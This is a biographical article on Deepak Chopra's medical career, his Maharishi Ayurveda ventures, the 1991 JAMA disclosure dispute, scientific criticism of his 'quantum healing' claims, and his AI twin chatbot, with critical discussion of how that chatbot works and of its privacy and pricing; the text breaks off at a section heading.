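# Deepak Chopra: from physician to wellness author to commentator on AI

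## Medical career and the turn to Ayurveda, 1969–1993

Deepak Chopra (born 1946) is an Indian-born American physician and author who became the United States' best-known advocate of Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Since 2019 he has lent his name to AI versions of himself, and in *Digital Dharma* (2024) he argues that chatbots can serve as spiritual guides. His years as a doctor are relevant to those later claims because his medical degree gives authority to advice that carries his name, and because the main controversy of the period was about what evidence he offered for a treatment and what he stood to earn from it.

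### Training and hospital posts

Chopra graduated from the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi in 1969 and began work as a doctor in rural India. By his own account, he spent six months in a village that lost its electricity whenever it rained. American hospitals were then recruiting overseas doctors to replace those serving in Vietnam. India had banned its doctors from taking the exam required to practise in the United States, so Chopra took it in Sri Lanka. In 1970 he started an internship at Muhlenberg Hospital in Plainfield, New Jersey.

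Between 1971 and 1977 he completed residencies at the Lahey Clinic and three Boston hospitals. Massachusetts licensed him in 1973. He obtained board certification in internal medicine and specialised in endocrinology, the branch of medicine that deals with hormones. The interaction between hormones and the nervous system drew him to the field, because he hoped to find in it a biological basis for the influence of thoughts and emotions. His interest in mind and body therefore predated his contact with any guru. In 1980 he became chief of staff at New England Memorial Hospital in Stoneham, outside Boston, and he also set up a private endocrinology practice.

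Chopra also taught at the medical schools of Tufts, Boston University and Harvard. Biographies tend to list the three schools without giving his rank or dates, so they support saying that he taught there, but not that he was a Harvard professor. His younger brother, Sanjiv Chopra, was a professor at Harvard. In 2016 the University of California, San Diego promoted Deepak Chopra from voluntary assistant clinical professor to voluntary full clinical professor in its department of family medicine and public health.

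In *Ayurveda and mind-body healing*, a 2018 study of Chopra's first memoir, Warrier describes him as a qualified doctor with little or no formal training in Ayurveda. He did not serve the years of apprenticeship under an experienced physician that practitioners in South Asia traditionally completed, or take the university degree that they usually take today.

### Ayurveda and the Maharishi's version of it

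Ayurveda attributes illness to an imbalance of three bodily humours, or doshas (wind, bile and phlegm), and treats it with diet, herbs and cleansing. Its modern Western promoters add meditation. The classical texts are roughly 2,000 years old, and their remedies include purging, enemas, induced vomiting, sweating and minor surgery. The physician Shah (2026) reviewed one of these texts, the *Caraka Samhita*, for other doctors. He noted that none of its many rules for staying healthy is supported by statistics or peer review, though he thought some of its ideas deserved further study.

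Transcendental Meditation (TM) is a technique of silently repeating a mantra, which the movement founded by Maharishi Mahesh Yogi teaches for a fee. In the mid-1980s the Maharishi introduced his own form of Ayurveda. He claimed that the tradition had lost its mental techniques during India's political upheavals and that he was restoring them. He taught that disease begins when a person loses connection with a "unified field" of pure consciousness, and that meditation restores the connection. Maharishi Ayurveda was largely new, although its promoters presented it as a revival. Warrier points out that the classical texts contain little about transforming consciousness and that classical practice typically doesn't include meditation.

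On a visit to New Delhi in 1981, Chopra met Brihaspati Dev Triguna, a prominent Ayurvedic physician, whose advice prompted him to look into Ayurveda. At the time he was drinking a lot of black coffee and smoking at least a pack of cigarettes a day, and he took up Transcendental Meditation to help him stop. In 1985 he met the Maharishi, who asked him to establish an Ayurvedic health centre, and he resigned from New England Memorial. The Maharishi also encouraged him to study under Triguna, but Warrier found no mention in the memoir of any sustained apprenticeship.

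Chopra attributed the change mainly to disenchantment with hospital medicine. He said that a doctor who only prescribes starts to feel like "a legalized drug pusher", and that 80 percent of prescribed drugs were of optional or marginal benefit. In his memoir, *Return of the Rishi* (1988), he recalled choosing medicine at sixteen after reading Sinclair Lewis's novel *Arrowsmith*, whose hero cares selflessly for the sick. In American wards, he wrote, he thought of patients as "the overdose" or "the heart attack" and seldom got to know them.

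One can accept all of this complaint about how hospitals treat people without concluding that Ayurveda cures disease. For that second claim, the memoir relies on stories. Time's *Deepak Chopra*, a 1996 profile, retells one about his grandfather, who was taking Ayurvedic medicine for a heart condition until Chopra's father, a cardiologist, insisted on a Western-style specialist. The grandfather switched and died two weeks later. Chopra leaves the reader to connect the two events, though an elderly heart patient might well have died in those weeks under either treatment. In another story, a physiology lecturer at his medical school buries a wandering ascetic in a wooden box for six days and digs him up alive, with readings that nobody in the laboratory can explain. Warrier argues that such episodes take the place of a qualification, so that Chopra's authority as a healer comes to rest on what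 he has witnessed and on what he has experienced in meditation.

### The Maharishi Ayurveda businesses

The new work was also a business. Chopra became medical director of the Maharishi Ayur-Veda Health Center in Lancaster, Massachusetts, which charged between $2,850 and $3,950 a week for massages, enemas and oil baths, plus $1,000 for TM lessons. Its patients included Elizabeth Taylor. He was founding president of the American Association of Ayurvedic Medicine and helped found Maharishi Ayur-Veda Products International, the sole distributor of the movement's herbal preparations. He was the company's president, treasurer and clerk until 1988, according to Hinduism Today's *Top American Medical Magazine Questions Propriety of Story Authors*, a broadly friendly report from the time. He said he had treated 10,000 patients since 1985. In 1989, the year he published *Quantum Healing*, the Maharishi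 gave him the title "Dhanvantari of Heaven and Earth", after the physician to the Hindu gods.

### The 1991 article in JAMA

*Maharishi Ayur-Ved* (Sharma, Triguna and Chopra, 1991) introduced Maharishi Ayurveda to readers of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), one of the world's most widely read medical journals. Hari Sharma was at the Ohio State University College of Medicine. The article appeared in May, in an issue devoted to traditional medicine. It gave some history and a summary of Ayurvedic physiology and psychology, and cited the TM movement's own research data in support. The three also held that Maharishi Ayurveda was more cost-effective than standard care. The product they promoted most was Maharishi Amrit Kalash, a herbal preparation that the products company sold.

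Medical journals ask authors to declare any financial connection with what they write about, so that editors and readers can allow for it. Hinduism Today gives a chronology of what JAMA and its reporter heard about the authors' ties to the company:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| October 1990 | The three authors write that they are consultants to the company |
| January 1991 | The three write that they have no association with the TM organisations |
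| By 17 June 1991 | Chopra acknowledges in an interview that he is a consultant |
| 20 June 1991 | Chopra writes by fax that he no longer has any connection with the company |
| August 1991 | JAMA prints a revised disclosure in which Chopra states that he is a board member |

Readers in May therefore did not learn that the authors had financial ties to organisations selling the products and services they discussed. Hinduism Today attributed this to carelessness and called Chopra and Sharma men of integrity. The October 1990 letter gives that view some support, since people who intend to hide an interest do not usually begin by declaring it. But the January letter replaced a disclosure with a denial, and Chopra's statements in June and August cannot all have been accurate. The American Medical Association, which publishes JAMA, was harsher. The Los Angeles Times, in *AMA Journal Says It Was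 Duped*, quoted the association's statement that the authors had supplied "grossly inaccurate signed financial disclosure forms".

By then JAMA had assigned the story to Andrew Skolnick, an associate editor in its news department. *Maharishi Ayur-Veda* (Skolnick, 1991), published in the journal that October, alleged a "widespread pattern of misinformation, deception and manipulation" of the press that extended well beyond the three authors. A year's supply of Amrit Kalash cost $1,000. Yagyas, ceremonies the movement arranged for sick people, cost from $3,300 to $11,500. Chopra denied that yagyas were part of Maharishi Ayurveda, but Skolnick reported that the Lancaster centre recommended them to its patients. He also described a 1987 scientific conference where speakers from the movement had submitted research abstracts and then promoted the product line in front of a television crew they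 had brought.

Time later judged the affair more mildly, describing it as a set of "small-bore misrepresentations" that were not fraud but were even further from rigorous science. It also noted that Skolnick had criticized the marketing without addressing the medical claims. He came closest to addressing them with pulse diagnosis. Chopra and Sharma claimed that a trained practitioner could detect asthma, diabetes and cancer by feeling the pulse. JAMA proposed a blinded test, in which the practitioner would not know who was ill. Chopra declined, saying that blinding would eliminate "the most crucial component of the experiment, which is consciousness".

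This refusal probably matters more than the disclosure forms for judging his later claims. An undeclared interest is a reason to check a claim with extra care, and the claim may still hold up, but Chopra ruled out the check. If the pulse carries information about a tumour, a practitioner should be able to detect it without being told who has one. If practitioners succeed only when they are told, that knowledge is enough to explain their success.

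When the *San Francisco Chronicle* reached him in Belgium, Chopra called the charges "hilariously comical", pointed to JAMA's own advertising income from the medical industry, and said he did not see how there could be a conflict of interest. In a letter that JAMA printed in October 1991, he and Sharma wrote that their critics relied on emotional and unfounded charges with few references, and mostly attacked the TM organisation rather than the medicine. The point about advertising is fair as far as it goes, but JAMA's advertisements were visible to its readers, unlike the membership of the herb company's board. Skolnick answered that the two men had neither denied concealing their ties nor apologised for it.

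Skolnick's own sources also had a stake. In a speech accepting an award from a sceptics' organisation, printed as Skolnick (1993) in *Free Speech and SLAPP Suits*, he thanked members of TM-EX, a support group for people who had left the movement, for much of the information and many of the documents behind the article. This calls for some caution about the picture of the movement as a whole. The finding on disclosure does not depend on these sources, because it rests on what the authors themselves wrote to the journal.

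In the same month, the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, found two physicians from the movement's unrecognised university in England guilty of serious professional misconduct. They had used Maharishi Ayurveda to treat patients with HIV and AIDS. The council struck both off the register, though one later returned.

### The lawsuits

In July 1992 two organisations that Chopra then headed, the Lancaster Foundation and the American Association for Ayur-Vedic Medicine, sued Skolnick, JAMA's editor George Lundberg and the American Medical Association for libel and interference with their business. They sought an injunction and $194 million in damages. The Ayur-Vedic association had already called the article "gutter journalism" in a press release. Skolnick, who had a stake in the matter as a defendant, regarded the case as a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation,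 which a plaintiff brings with little hope of winning in order to exhaust a critic and deter others.

In the first ruling, in August 1992, Judge Charles Kocoras of the federal court in Chicago refused to stop JAMA and Skolnick from publishing statements about the plaintiffs. He noted that the plaintiffs had not alleged that the statements about them were false or misleading, found that their disparagement claim had little chance of success, and treated the disputed passages as fair comment on a matter of public concern.

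Accounts of how the suit ended differ. *Time* reported that it was settled in 1993. Lewis (1998), in *AMA Directorate Tries Old Remedy*, an article in a science writers' newsletter, wrote that the plaintiffs "lost." In 1997 *Newsweek* reported, on the word of Chopra's lawyer, a settlement for an undisclosed amount, but later corrected this, stating that there had been no monetary settlement. The most specific account is that the case was dismissed without prejudice in March 1993, which left the plaintiffs free to file it again. That is consistent with an agreement to drop the case without payment, but not with a final defeat. "Lost" is accurate only for the attempt to get an injunction. No trial tested Skolnick's article, and the plaintiffs collected nothing.

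A second suit concerned a patient, David Flint, who had died of leukaemia. His widow, Jonie, sued Chopra, Triguna and a Maharishi Ayurveda centre in Palo Alto, California, in 1994. Chopra had prescribed a "primordial sound" technique for Flint. Two months later, according to the complaint, Triguna declared him cured; Flint followed Triguna's treatments for nine months, at a cost of more than $10,000, and died. Chopra's lawyers answered that he had seen Flint for 45 minutes of spiritual counsel, and that Flint had signed a form acknowledging that sound therapy was no substitute for conventional treatment. The suit was eventually dismissed. Time thought it odd that Chopra, in a letter insisting on his own minimal role, did not defend Triguna, whom his books had praised as perhaps the greatest living Ayurvedic physician.

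### The break with the movement

Chopra was leaving the TM movement by the time the first suit ended. He moved to California in 1993, in January by some accounts and in June by others, to run an institute for mind-body medicine at Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group. Despite the JAMA affair, the National Institutes of Health appointed him to an ad hoc panel on alternative medicine, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Physician-Author Deepak Chopra Dispenses Wisdom of His Native India*. He gave up clinical work and by 1996 had not applied for a California medical licence. He obtained one in 2004.

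On 12 July 1993 Chopra appeared on Oprah Winfrey's television programme. Four days later the movement's national council wrote to TM centres across the United States, telling them not to promote him. The movement also removed his name and books from its literature and health centres. His title passed to Tony Nader, a neuroscientist.

Chopra published his fullest version of the quarrel in February 2008, eight days after the Maharishi died. *Deepak Chopra's 'Physics'* (Hassani, 2016), a hostile article by a physicist, quotes the central scene. By Chopra's account, the Maharishi told him in July 1993 that people were accusing him of competing with his teacher, asked him to stop travelling and writing books and live at the ashram, and gave him twenty-four hours to decide. Chopra has also said that the atmosphere around the Maharishi had come to seem cultish. The Maharishi claimed that Chopra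 had been competing for his position as guru, which Chopra denied. Hassani sides with the Maharishi and describes Chopra as a disciple trying to take the guru's followers for personal gain.

His best evidence is a comparison of printings of *Quantum Healing*. Up to the fourteenth printing, Chopra dedicates the book to the Maharishi and traces its central idea to their meetings. From the sixteenth on, every mention of the Maharishi is gone, and the bibliography still gives its total as eleven books but lists nine, because his two have been removed. The deletions show that Chopra withdrew his earlier acknowledgment of a debt to the Maharishi without telling readers. They are weaker evidence about who started the quarrel, since the movement was removing Chopra's name at about the same time.

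Most of the other explanations involve money. The religion scholar Cynthia Ann Humes writes that the Maharishi worried about Chopra and others teaching rival systems at lower prices. The philosopher Robert Carroll thinks Chopra left because the movement had become a hindrance to his success. Chopra told Time that the Maharishi tried to prohibit the speaking and writing that provided Chopra's income.

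The ultimatum was probably not the original cause of the break, because Chopra had taken the job in California before July. The damage from the JAMA affair was an earlier motive, and both Warrier and Time count it among the causes. Chopra had also begun to worry that a close association with TM would keep Ayurveda from being accepted as legitimate medicine.

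## Bestselling books, the Chopra Center and scientific criticism, 1993–2023

Chopra appeared on Oprah Winfrey's programme in July 1993 with his book *Ageless Body, Timeless Mind: The Quantum Alternative to Growing Old*. The paediatrician Paul Offit writes in *Do You Believe in Magic?* (2013), a book critical of alternative medicine, that it sold 137,000 copies within a day and 400,000 by the end of the week. According to Time, Chopra had produced a series of bestsellers and sold six million copies by 1996.

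### Ageless Body, Timeless Mind

The book's main claim is that awareness can slow, stop or reverse ageing. Chopra holds that a "quantum mechanical body", made of energy and information, underlies the physical one, and that state of mind acts on this deeper body and so determines how fast a person ages. Ageing, he writes, "can speed up, slow down, stop for a time, and even reverse itself". He has called it learned behaviour, told readers "You can tell your body not to age", and warned that cynical mistrust speeds it up. *New age hero* (Ahuja, 2000) lists ten ways to reverse ageing that he offered at a talk in Delhi. The first is to see one's body as a field of information and energy. Chopra, who turned 80 in October 2026, has said he expects to live "way beyond 100".

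Part of this is ordinary endocrinology. Stress changes hormone levels, and prolonged stress can damage health, so it is reasonable to think that calmer people may stay well for longer. But it doesn't follow that ageing stops, let alone reverses. To support that, Chopra would need to show that people who followed his advice aged more slowly, on an agreed biological measure, than similar people who did not. Robert Carroll, who compiled the *Skeptic's Dictionary*, called the promise of longer life a "false hope".

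Robert Sapolsky, a biologist known for his research on stress, sued Chopra for copyright infringement, alleging that the book used five passages of his text and a table on the endocrinology of stress without proper attribution. The two settled out of court, and Chopra credited the material to Sapolsky. The dispute was about attribution and did not test the book's claims, but it showed that some of the book's best-founded material was another scientist's work in endocrinology, the field in which Chopra had specialised.

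### Quantum healing

The idea of a quantum body came from *Quantum Healing* (1989), which Chopra wrote while he was still with the Maharishi. He defined quantum healing as the ability of one mode of consciousness, the mind, to correct mistakes in another, the body. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Consciousness comes before matter. Human beings are "thoughts that have learned to create a physical machine", and thoughts and feelings give rise to everything that happens in their cells.
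2. The body therefore has a deeper level, made of energy and information, that the senses can't detect. Chopra calls this the quantum level.
3. Disease involves an error at that level. Chopra accepted that HIV causes AIDS, but wrote that DNA "hears" the virus and mistakes it for a friendly sound.
4. A change in consciousness can correct the error, and the body then recovers. Ayurvedic sound techniques are one way to bring this about. When a cancer disappears without treatment, Chopra's explanation is that the patient has jumped to a level of consciousness at which cancer cannot exist.

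Quantum mechanics is the physics of matter and light at very small scales. A quantum jump is an atom's change from one energy level to another, and physicists can calculate how much energy it takes. Entanglement is a connection between particles that makes measurements on them correlate even when they are far apart. In *Quantum Healing*, Chopra concluded that entanglement links everything in the universe and must therefore create consciousness.

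Physicists have two main objections to Chopra's use of quantum mechanics. The first is that interference and entanglement are hard to preserve in large, warm objects, because constant contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. Whether such effects matter in the brain is disputed, but even if they do, it wouldn't follow that a thought can remove a tumour. The second is that Chopra uses the theory's vocabulary without its mathematics. A physicist who says that an atom has changed state is referring to a measurable quantity, but Chopra names no quantity that changes when a patient reaches a new level of consciousness. The body's chemistry does depend on quantum mechanics, like all chemistry, but the theory provides no way for intentions to rearrange atoms.

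Some critics worried mainly about patients. The physicist Robert Park called Chopra's cancer theories a cruel fiction, because patients who relied on them might miss a real chance of a cure and then feel guilty for being ill. Lawrence Schneiderman, a professor of medicine, wrote that Chopra's programme for treating and preventing AIDS had "no supporting empirical data". Chopra said in 2000 that his AIDS patients were combining mainstream medicine with herbs, meditation and yoga. This partly addresses Park's concern about missed treatment, but it doesn't provide the data Schneiderman said was missing.

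In 2007 the biologist Richard Dawkins interviewed Chopra for the British television documentary *The Enemies of Reason*. Chopra told him that "quantum" was a metaphor and had little to do with quantum theory in physics.

This reply has some merit. In a passage quoted by the *Skeptic's Dictionary*, Chopra explains the quantum level as "a level which is not manifest at a sensory level". Physicists don't define it that way, and a generous reader could take "quantum" as a metaphor for invisible bodily processes. Chopra has also become less sure of his early work. He told Melwani, who profiled him for *Hinduism Today*, that he had been "much more definitive" in his earlier books.

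But the same passage also states that bodies "ultimately are" fields of information, intelligence and energy, and describes healing as a shift in those fields. That reads as an account of how healing works. The argument about entanglement also fails if entanglement is only a metaphor, since a metaphor can't create consciousness. In 2001 Chopra tried on ABC News to relax a person in another room by concentrating, and said that people can "in fact" influence each other from a distance. In 2011, four years after the interview with Dawkins, he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff published a chapter called *The "Quantum Soul": A Scientific Hypothesis*.

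The reply that the physics is a metaphor fits the phrase "quantum healing" better than it fits the books. If the physics is a metaphor, it gives no reason to believe that the mind can cure cancer, and that claim has to rest on results in patients. Chopra doesn't seem to have accepted this. The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made a similar complaint in a 2010 debate with Chopra, saying that Chopra was merging the physicist's and the spiritual teacher's ways of using language in a "completely unprincipled way".

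### The 2015 study of his tweets

In the best-known experiment involving Chopra's writing, *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) investigated why some people see deep meaning in sentences that have none. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech designed to impress and produced without concern for the truth. They used two websites that assemble random sentences from impressive words. One site draws its words from Chopra's tweets and produces sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

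In the first of four studies, 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students averaged above 3. The second study added ten of Chopra's real tweets, including "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness". The researchers paid Americans to take part online, didn't tell them who had written what, and analysed the answers of 187 of them. The tweets averaged 2.77 and the random sentences 2.46, a statistically reliable difference. People who rated one set highly also tended to rate the other highly, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match).

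That correlation is the most damaging result for Chopra, because readers apparently responded to the tweets and the random sentences in much the same way. Some people's tendency to rate everything highly can't fully explain it, since in the third study ratings of ordinary motivational quotations correlated at only 0.38 with a combined score for the tweets and random sentences.

Some of the resemblance, though, comes from how the researchers chose their material. They picked tweets that seemed vague, and wrote that these should not be taken as representative of Chopra's tweets or work. Many of the random sentences also used his vocabulary. A rating of profundity can't show whether a sentence means anything, since its author may have had a definite idea but failed to convey it in ten words on Twitter. The experiments also did not measure Chopra's intentions, although Frankfurt's definition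 depends on them. They support the fairly narrow conclusion that some of Chopra's tweets and the random sentences impress the same people to a similar degree.

Even Skeptic, a magazine critical of Chopra, complained that the press had simplified the findings in smug headlines, some of which announced that people who like such quotations are less intelligent. In the second study, people with higher scores for verbal ability and reasoning did give the sentences lower ratings, but each score accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in ratings between people.

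### Meditation and the case for Chopra

Meditation is the best-supported part of Chopra's advice. Goyal and colleagues reviewed 47 trials with about 3,500 participants for *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2014. They found moderate evidence that mindfulness programmes reduce anxiety, depression and pain, but no evidence that meditation works better than exercise, drugs or other active treatments. The evidence was weaker for mantra meditation, the type Chopra took up in the 1980s. The charity Cancer Research UK says there is no scientific evidence that Ayurvedic medicine can treat or cure any disease. Someone who follows Chopra's advice to meditate may well feel better, but that would not confirm his explanation of why.

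Chopra answers such criticism by arguing that the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they expect to, is "real medicine" because it triggers the body's own healing. This is reasonable for pain or anxiety, but it is a poor defence of claims about cancer or AIDS, where patients can feel better even though the disease has not improved.

His defenders mostly value him for something other than the physics. Rita Kumar, a doctor who had known Chopra for years and used mind-body methods alongside Western medicine, told Time that physical treatment fails if it neglects the mind and soul, and that mind-body medicine must meet "the same standards as anything else". In a later Time profile, Ptolemy Tompkins described Chopra as beloved and wrote that the appeal of his message of love, health and happiness had made him rich. Chopra told the Los Angeles Times that most people are looking for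 something to give their lives meaning.

He has also acknowledged limits to his advice. In Gladstone's *Profile*, from around 2000, he called for a "complementary approach" and said that if he broke his leg he would need an orthopaedic surgeon, because meditating would do no good. The American Medical Association denounced him in 1991 but was later among the institutions that granted education credits to physicians who studied at his centre, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

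### From Sharp HealthCare to the Chopra Center

At Sharp HealthCare, Chopra ran a clinic in a resort in Del Mar, California, that charged $4,000 a week and counted Michael Jackson's family among its clients. When Sharp changed ownership in 1996, Chopra left and founded the Chopra Center for Wellbeing in nearby La Jolla with the neurologist David Simon. The centre later moved to a resort in Carlsbad. It taught meditation and Ayurveda, and its medical group also offered standard treatment.

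In these years Chopra was still without a California licence, and said he did not see patients as a doctor. Encyclopedia.com says that he wanted to be free to teach and write, and that he stopped putting "M.D." after his name. But in February 1996 the Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, quoted an advertisement for one of his seminars that used the title: "Live! Deepak Chopra, M.D., at a location near you". *New York* magazine had noted the year before that his publishers put the degree, which he was entitled to use, on book covers to promote the books and bolster their claims.

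By then Chopra had 15 books, 30 video and audio series and two public television specials, according to the Deseret News. More than 2,300 people in Salt Lake City had paid between $25 and $40 each to hear him. His company, Infinite Possibilities International, grew to six subsidiaries and more than 100 employees. By 2005 he could charge $25,000 to $30,000 for a lecture and gave five or six a month. Offit wrote that the whole business grossed about $20 million a year and that a year's supply of its anti-ageing products could cost up to $10,000.

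*The Seven Spiritual Laws of Success* (1994) spent 72 weeks on the New York Times bestseller list. The psychologist Blackmore (2023), who shared a stage with Chopra at a 2012 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona, agreed with many of his spiritual ideas but objected that he had turned them into ways of making money. The success in the book's title, she wrote, was "plain old money and power". She recalled that as soon as she finished speaking at the conference, Chopra leapt from his armchair, stood over her and lectured her on Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy.

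In 2009 Chopra set up the Chopra Foundation, a non-profit that raises money to promote and research alternative health. It sponsors a conference called Sages and Scientists, whose themes include his view that consciousness is fundamental. In his Scientific American article *My Doubts about Deepak Chopra and the Monetization of Meditation*, the journalist John Horgan wrote that he had enjoyed the meeting "in spite of the occasional whiff of hucksterism".

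### The sale of Chopra Global

In March 2023, Chopra sold much of his commercial business, by then called Chopra Global, to The Healing Company, a firm founded the year before to buy health and wellness brands. Modern Retail's *How The Healing Company is building a health and wellness rollup* (2023), dated 15 March, places the sale in the previous week. Fortune (2023) gives a reported price of $20 million, about what Offit had estimated the business grossed in one year.

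According to the companies' announcement, which citybiz carried, The Healing Company bought Chopra's physical products, meditation app and licensed experiences, such as a health retreat at an Arizona resort. A separate agreement gave it a perpetual licence covering Chopra's content, community and brand. The deal was therefore more limited than the sale of the whole company that reports often describe. Deepak Chopra had joined The Healing Company when it launched in 2022 and stayed on as its chief scientific adviser, according to Rehfeldt (2023) in *The Healing Company Acquires Well-being Businesses of Deepak Chopra*.

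The buyer was a small company whose shares traded over the counter, outside the main stock exchanges. It had made only one other acquisition in the previous four months, of Your Super, a maker of plant-based food mixes, but said it was on track to complete 15 more. Accounts differ on whether the Chopra Center in Carlsbad closed after the sale. According to EBSCO, it continued as the Center for Holistic Wellbeing, with no connection to Chopra.

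Chopra kept working under his own name. In October 2023, Fortune reported that he and the cruise line Swan Hellenic were offering five- to eight-day wellness voyages for $4,394 to $9,422.

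## Technology ventures and the AI versions of Chopra, 2012–2025

Chopra sought ways to reach people through technology long before chatbots became common. In 2012 he joined the advisory board of State.com, a start-up that collected people's opinions and let others browse them. He also began work on a wellness app with Poonacha Machaiah, a software engineer from the telecommunications industry who later became chief executive of the Chopra Foundation.

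The app, Jiyo, came out in 2016. It offered videos by Chopra and others, a community of users, and a way to find nearby yoga and meditation studios. According to CNNMoney's *Deepak Chopra launches a wellness app* (2016), it was free, with premium features for $1.99 a month, and Chopra wanted one billion people to work on improving themselves, after which social transformation "would automatically happen". When Jiyo announced the test version, it already planned to use phones, sensors and predictive analytics to offer each user suitable content. Reddy, in *Apollo Life partners Jiyo wellness digital platform*, reported the company's projection that a partnership with an Indian hospital group would bring the service to nearly 1.5 million users.

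In *Democratizing Access To Well-Being* (LEADERS), Machaiah describes Jiyo as the first of three ventures with Chopra. The second was Seva.Love, a virtual world devoted to well-being, and the third is Cyberhuman.ai, the company behind the current AI version of Chopra.

### The versions of Digital Deepak

An AI twin is a chatbot or avatar built to answer as a particular person would, using that person's writings and recordings. Chopra's is usually called Digital Deepak. Between 2019 and 2025, the press and his business partners announced its launch at least five times, though not always for the same product.

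AI Foundation, a company that hoped to give everyone in the world their own AI, made the first version, an avatar that looked and spoke like Chopra. He demonstrated it at his Sages and Scientists conference in November 2019, and in December the company announced that the avatar would give personal advice, assess users' quality of life and lead daily meditations. The public could only join a waiting list. At the end of the month, after Chopra had shown the avatar on *Good Morning America*, the company's *We are Powering Digital Deepak, Dr. Chopra's Own AI* (2019) still described the app as "coming soon".

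A meditation app with personalised sessions came out in January 2021, according to AI Foundation's *Bloomberg On the Launch of Wellness Icon Deepak Chopra's 'AI Twin'* (2021). Its scope was much narrower than that of an adviser on every aspect of well-being.

The June 2024 version had a different developer and was the first that visitors could simply question in writing. Twin Protocol (2024) supplied the twin, Cyberhuman was to add health diagnostics and recommendations, and Dectec was building a digital wallet for purchases. Chopra presented the twin on 20 June at the Cannes advertising festival. It answered from a subset of his books, in text and in an AI-generated voice, and was free. A Lotus in the Mud's *Get your free appointment with Deepak Chopra's AI twin* (2024) compared it to "a private, cozy therapy session" and reported that a hologram was planned. CBS later dated the launch to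 May and Bloomberg to June, so a version may have been online before Cannes.

In December 2024 the twin became a paid service at a new address, DeepakChopra.ai. Chopra and Machaiah presented it at a business conference in Bangalore as a product of Cyberhuman, which they had founded together. The announcement, *DeepakChopra.AI Launches A Revolutionary AI-Powered Platform for Elevating Spiritual Intelligence* (2024), credited Cyberhuman's own AI engine and did not mention Twin Protocol. It recommended the service to Indian entrepreneurs and office workers under stress, and named the payments company Supertab as the partner for pay-as-you-go access. Two weeks later the Indian business newspaper Mint described the platform as still in beta testing.

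The last launch is the hardest to distinguish from earlier ones, and was probably a new edition of an existing service. Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger* (2025) dates it to 28 November 2025 and describes an AI companion to all of Chopra's work: 95 books, thousands of videos and decades of talks. Chopra had already said on Jay Shetty's podcast that April that the twin contained 98 of his books, his newspaper columns and forty years of daily answers to readers. In September, Supertab's *400% Uptick in Conversions* (2025) described DeepakChopra.ai as a companion that already offered conversations and guided meditations.

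### From a question to an answer

Chopra has said that his AI twin uses retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a large language model is first given passages found in a chosen collection and then writes its answer from them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write and to answer questions. On its own, such a model answers from patterns it learned in training, so it may attribute to Chopra something he never wrote.

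The reporter Mikhail (2024), in *Wellness leader Deepak Chopra launched an AI digital twin*, typed in the question "How can I begin meditating if I never have tried to before?" If the twin is built the way such systems usually are, the question went through these steps:

1. The developers had already cut Chopra's books and talks into short passages and stored each one with a string of numbers representing its meaning. Passages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
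2. The software turned the question into numbers of the same kind and looked for the closest passages, presumably Chopra's instructions for beginners.
3. It passed those passages to a language model, together with the question and a standing instruction to answer as Chopra would.
4. The model wrote a reply. It told the user to find a quiet place, take a few deep breaths, focus on the area of the heart and practise for five to ten minutes daily.
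5. A voice program read the reply aloud in an imitation of Chopra's voice.

The twin can also ask users questions. Chopra says that if a user complains of poor sleep, it will ask about mealtimes, bedtime and waking, then make some suggestions, and finally offer a sleep meditation.

### Is it a large language model?

Chopra has described his AI twin in several ways. According to a 2024 CBS News report, *Deepak Chopra on why he believes artificial intelligence could be a spiritual guide*, the twin is not a large language model, does not use search engines and draws only on things he has said or written. On the podcast, he said he no longer trusted large language models because they make up an answer when they don't have one. He called his own "a small language model" and also "a RAG model", short for retrieval-augmented generation.

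Most of this is consistent. Retrieval supplies a model with material and works with a model of any size. There is no agreed size at which a small language model becomes a large one, so "small" and "not large" are also compatible.

Chopra's AI twin almost certainly relies on a language model trained on other people's text. His ninety-eight books come to perhaps eight million words, while language models generally need billions to learn to write fluently. A model trained only on his books would struggle to hold a conversation in English, let alone in Arabic. His statements that the system contains only his work make more sense as a description of where its advice comes from than of the program that writes the sentences. He told CBS that AI in general is "a database", and if he thinks of his twin that way, it would explain why he denies that it is a language model of the usual kind.

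He also told Mikhail that the twin "doesn't hallucinate" because it consults only his work. Retrieving passages from source texts reduces invention, but a model can still misread a passage or add to it. Chopra told Shetty that when CNN asked the twin what it had eaten for breakfast, it replied that it was a machine and didn't really experience hunger. The answer was sensible, but it counts against his claim because it can hardly have come from one of his books.

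Retrieval also doesn't keep the advice up to date by itself. Someone has to remove old passages from the collection or mark them as superseded, although Chopra said on the podcast that the method deletes his obsolete statements and replaces them. His books go back to the 1980s and include *Quantum Healing*, which makes claims about cancer and AIDS. A twin that quotes him faithfully could repeat those claims, and its collection would include no other author's work to correct them.

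### Languages, privacy and price

The 2024 version worked in English, Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Chopra said in April 2025 that versions for China and Russia would follow within two or three months.

Chopra told CBS that what users typed would remain anonymous and would not be stored, an important promise for a service that invites people to discuss illness, sex and divorce. The official Deepak Chopra app includes access to DeepakChopra.ai, and its page on Apple's App Store lists user content, location, contact details and usage data among the things the app may collect and link to a user's identity. This does not strictly contradict the promise, which concerned an earlier website, because the notice covers the whole app, including its community and purchases. But app users can't rely on the promise. Chopra also plans to connect the twin to smartwatches and Oura rings so that it can tailor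 advice to a person's sleep, which would be hard to do without keeping some personal data.

Prabhakaran (2024), in *Deepak Chopra's latest vision* in Mint, gave the price of Chopra's AI twin as $1 for an hour or $6 for a month. A year later, Religion News Service gave it as 50 cents for half an hour or $10 for a month. The hourly rate had not changed, but the monthly price had risen by two-thirds. At the later prices, the subscription is cheaper only for someone who uses the twin for more than ten hours a month.

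### Liz Bucar's test

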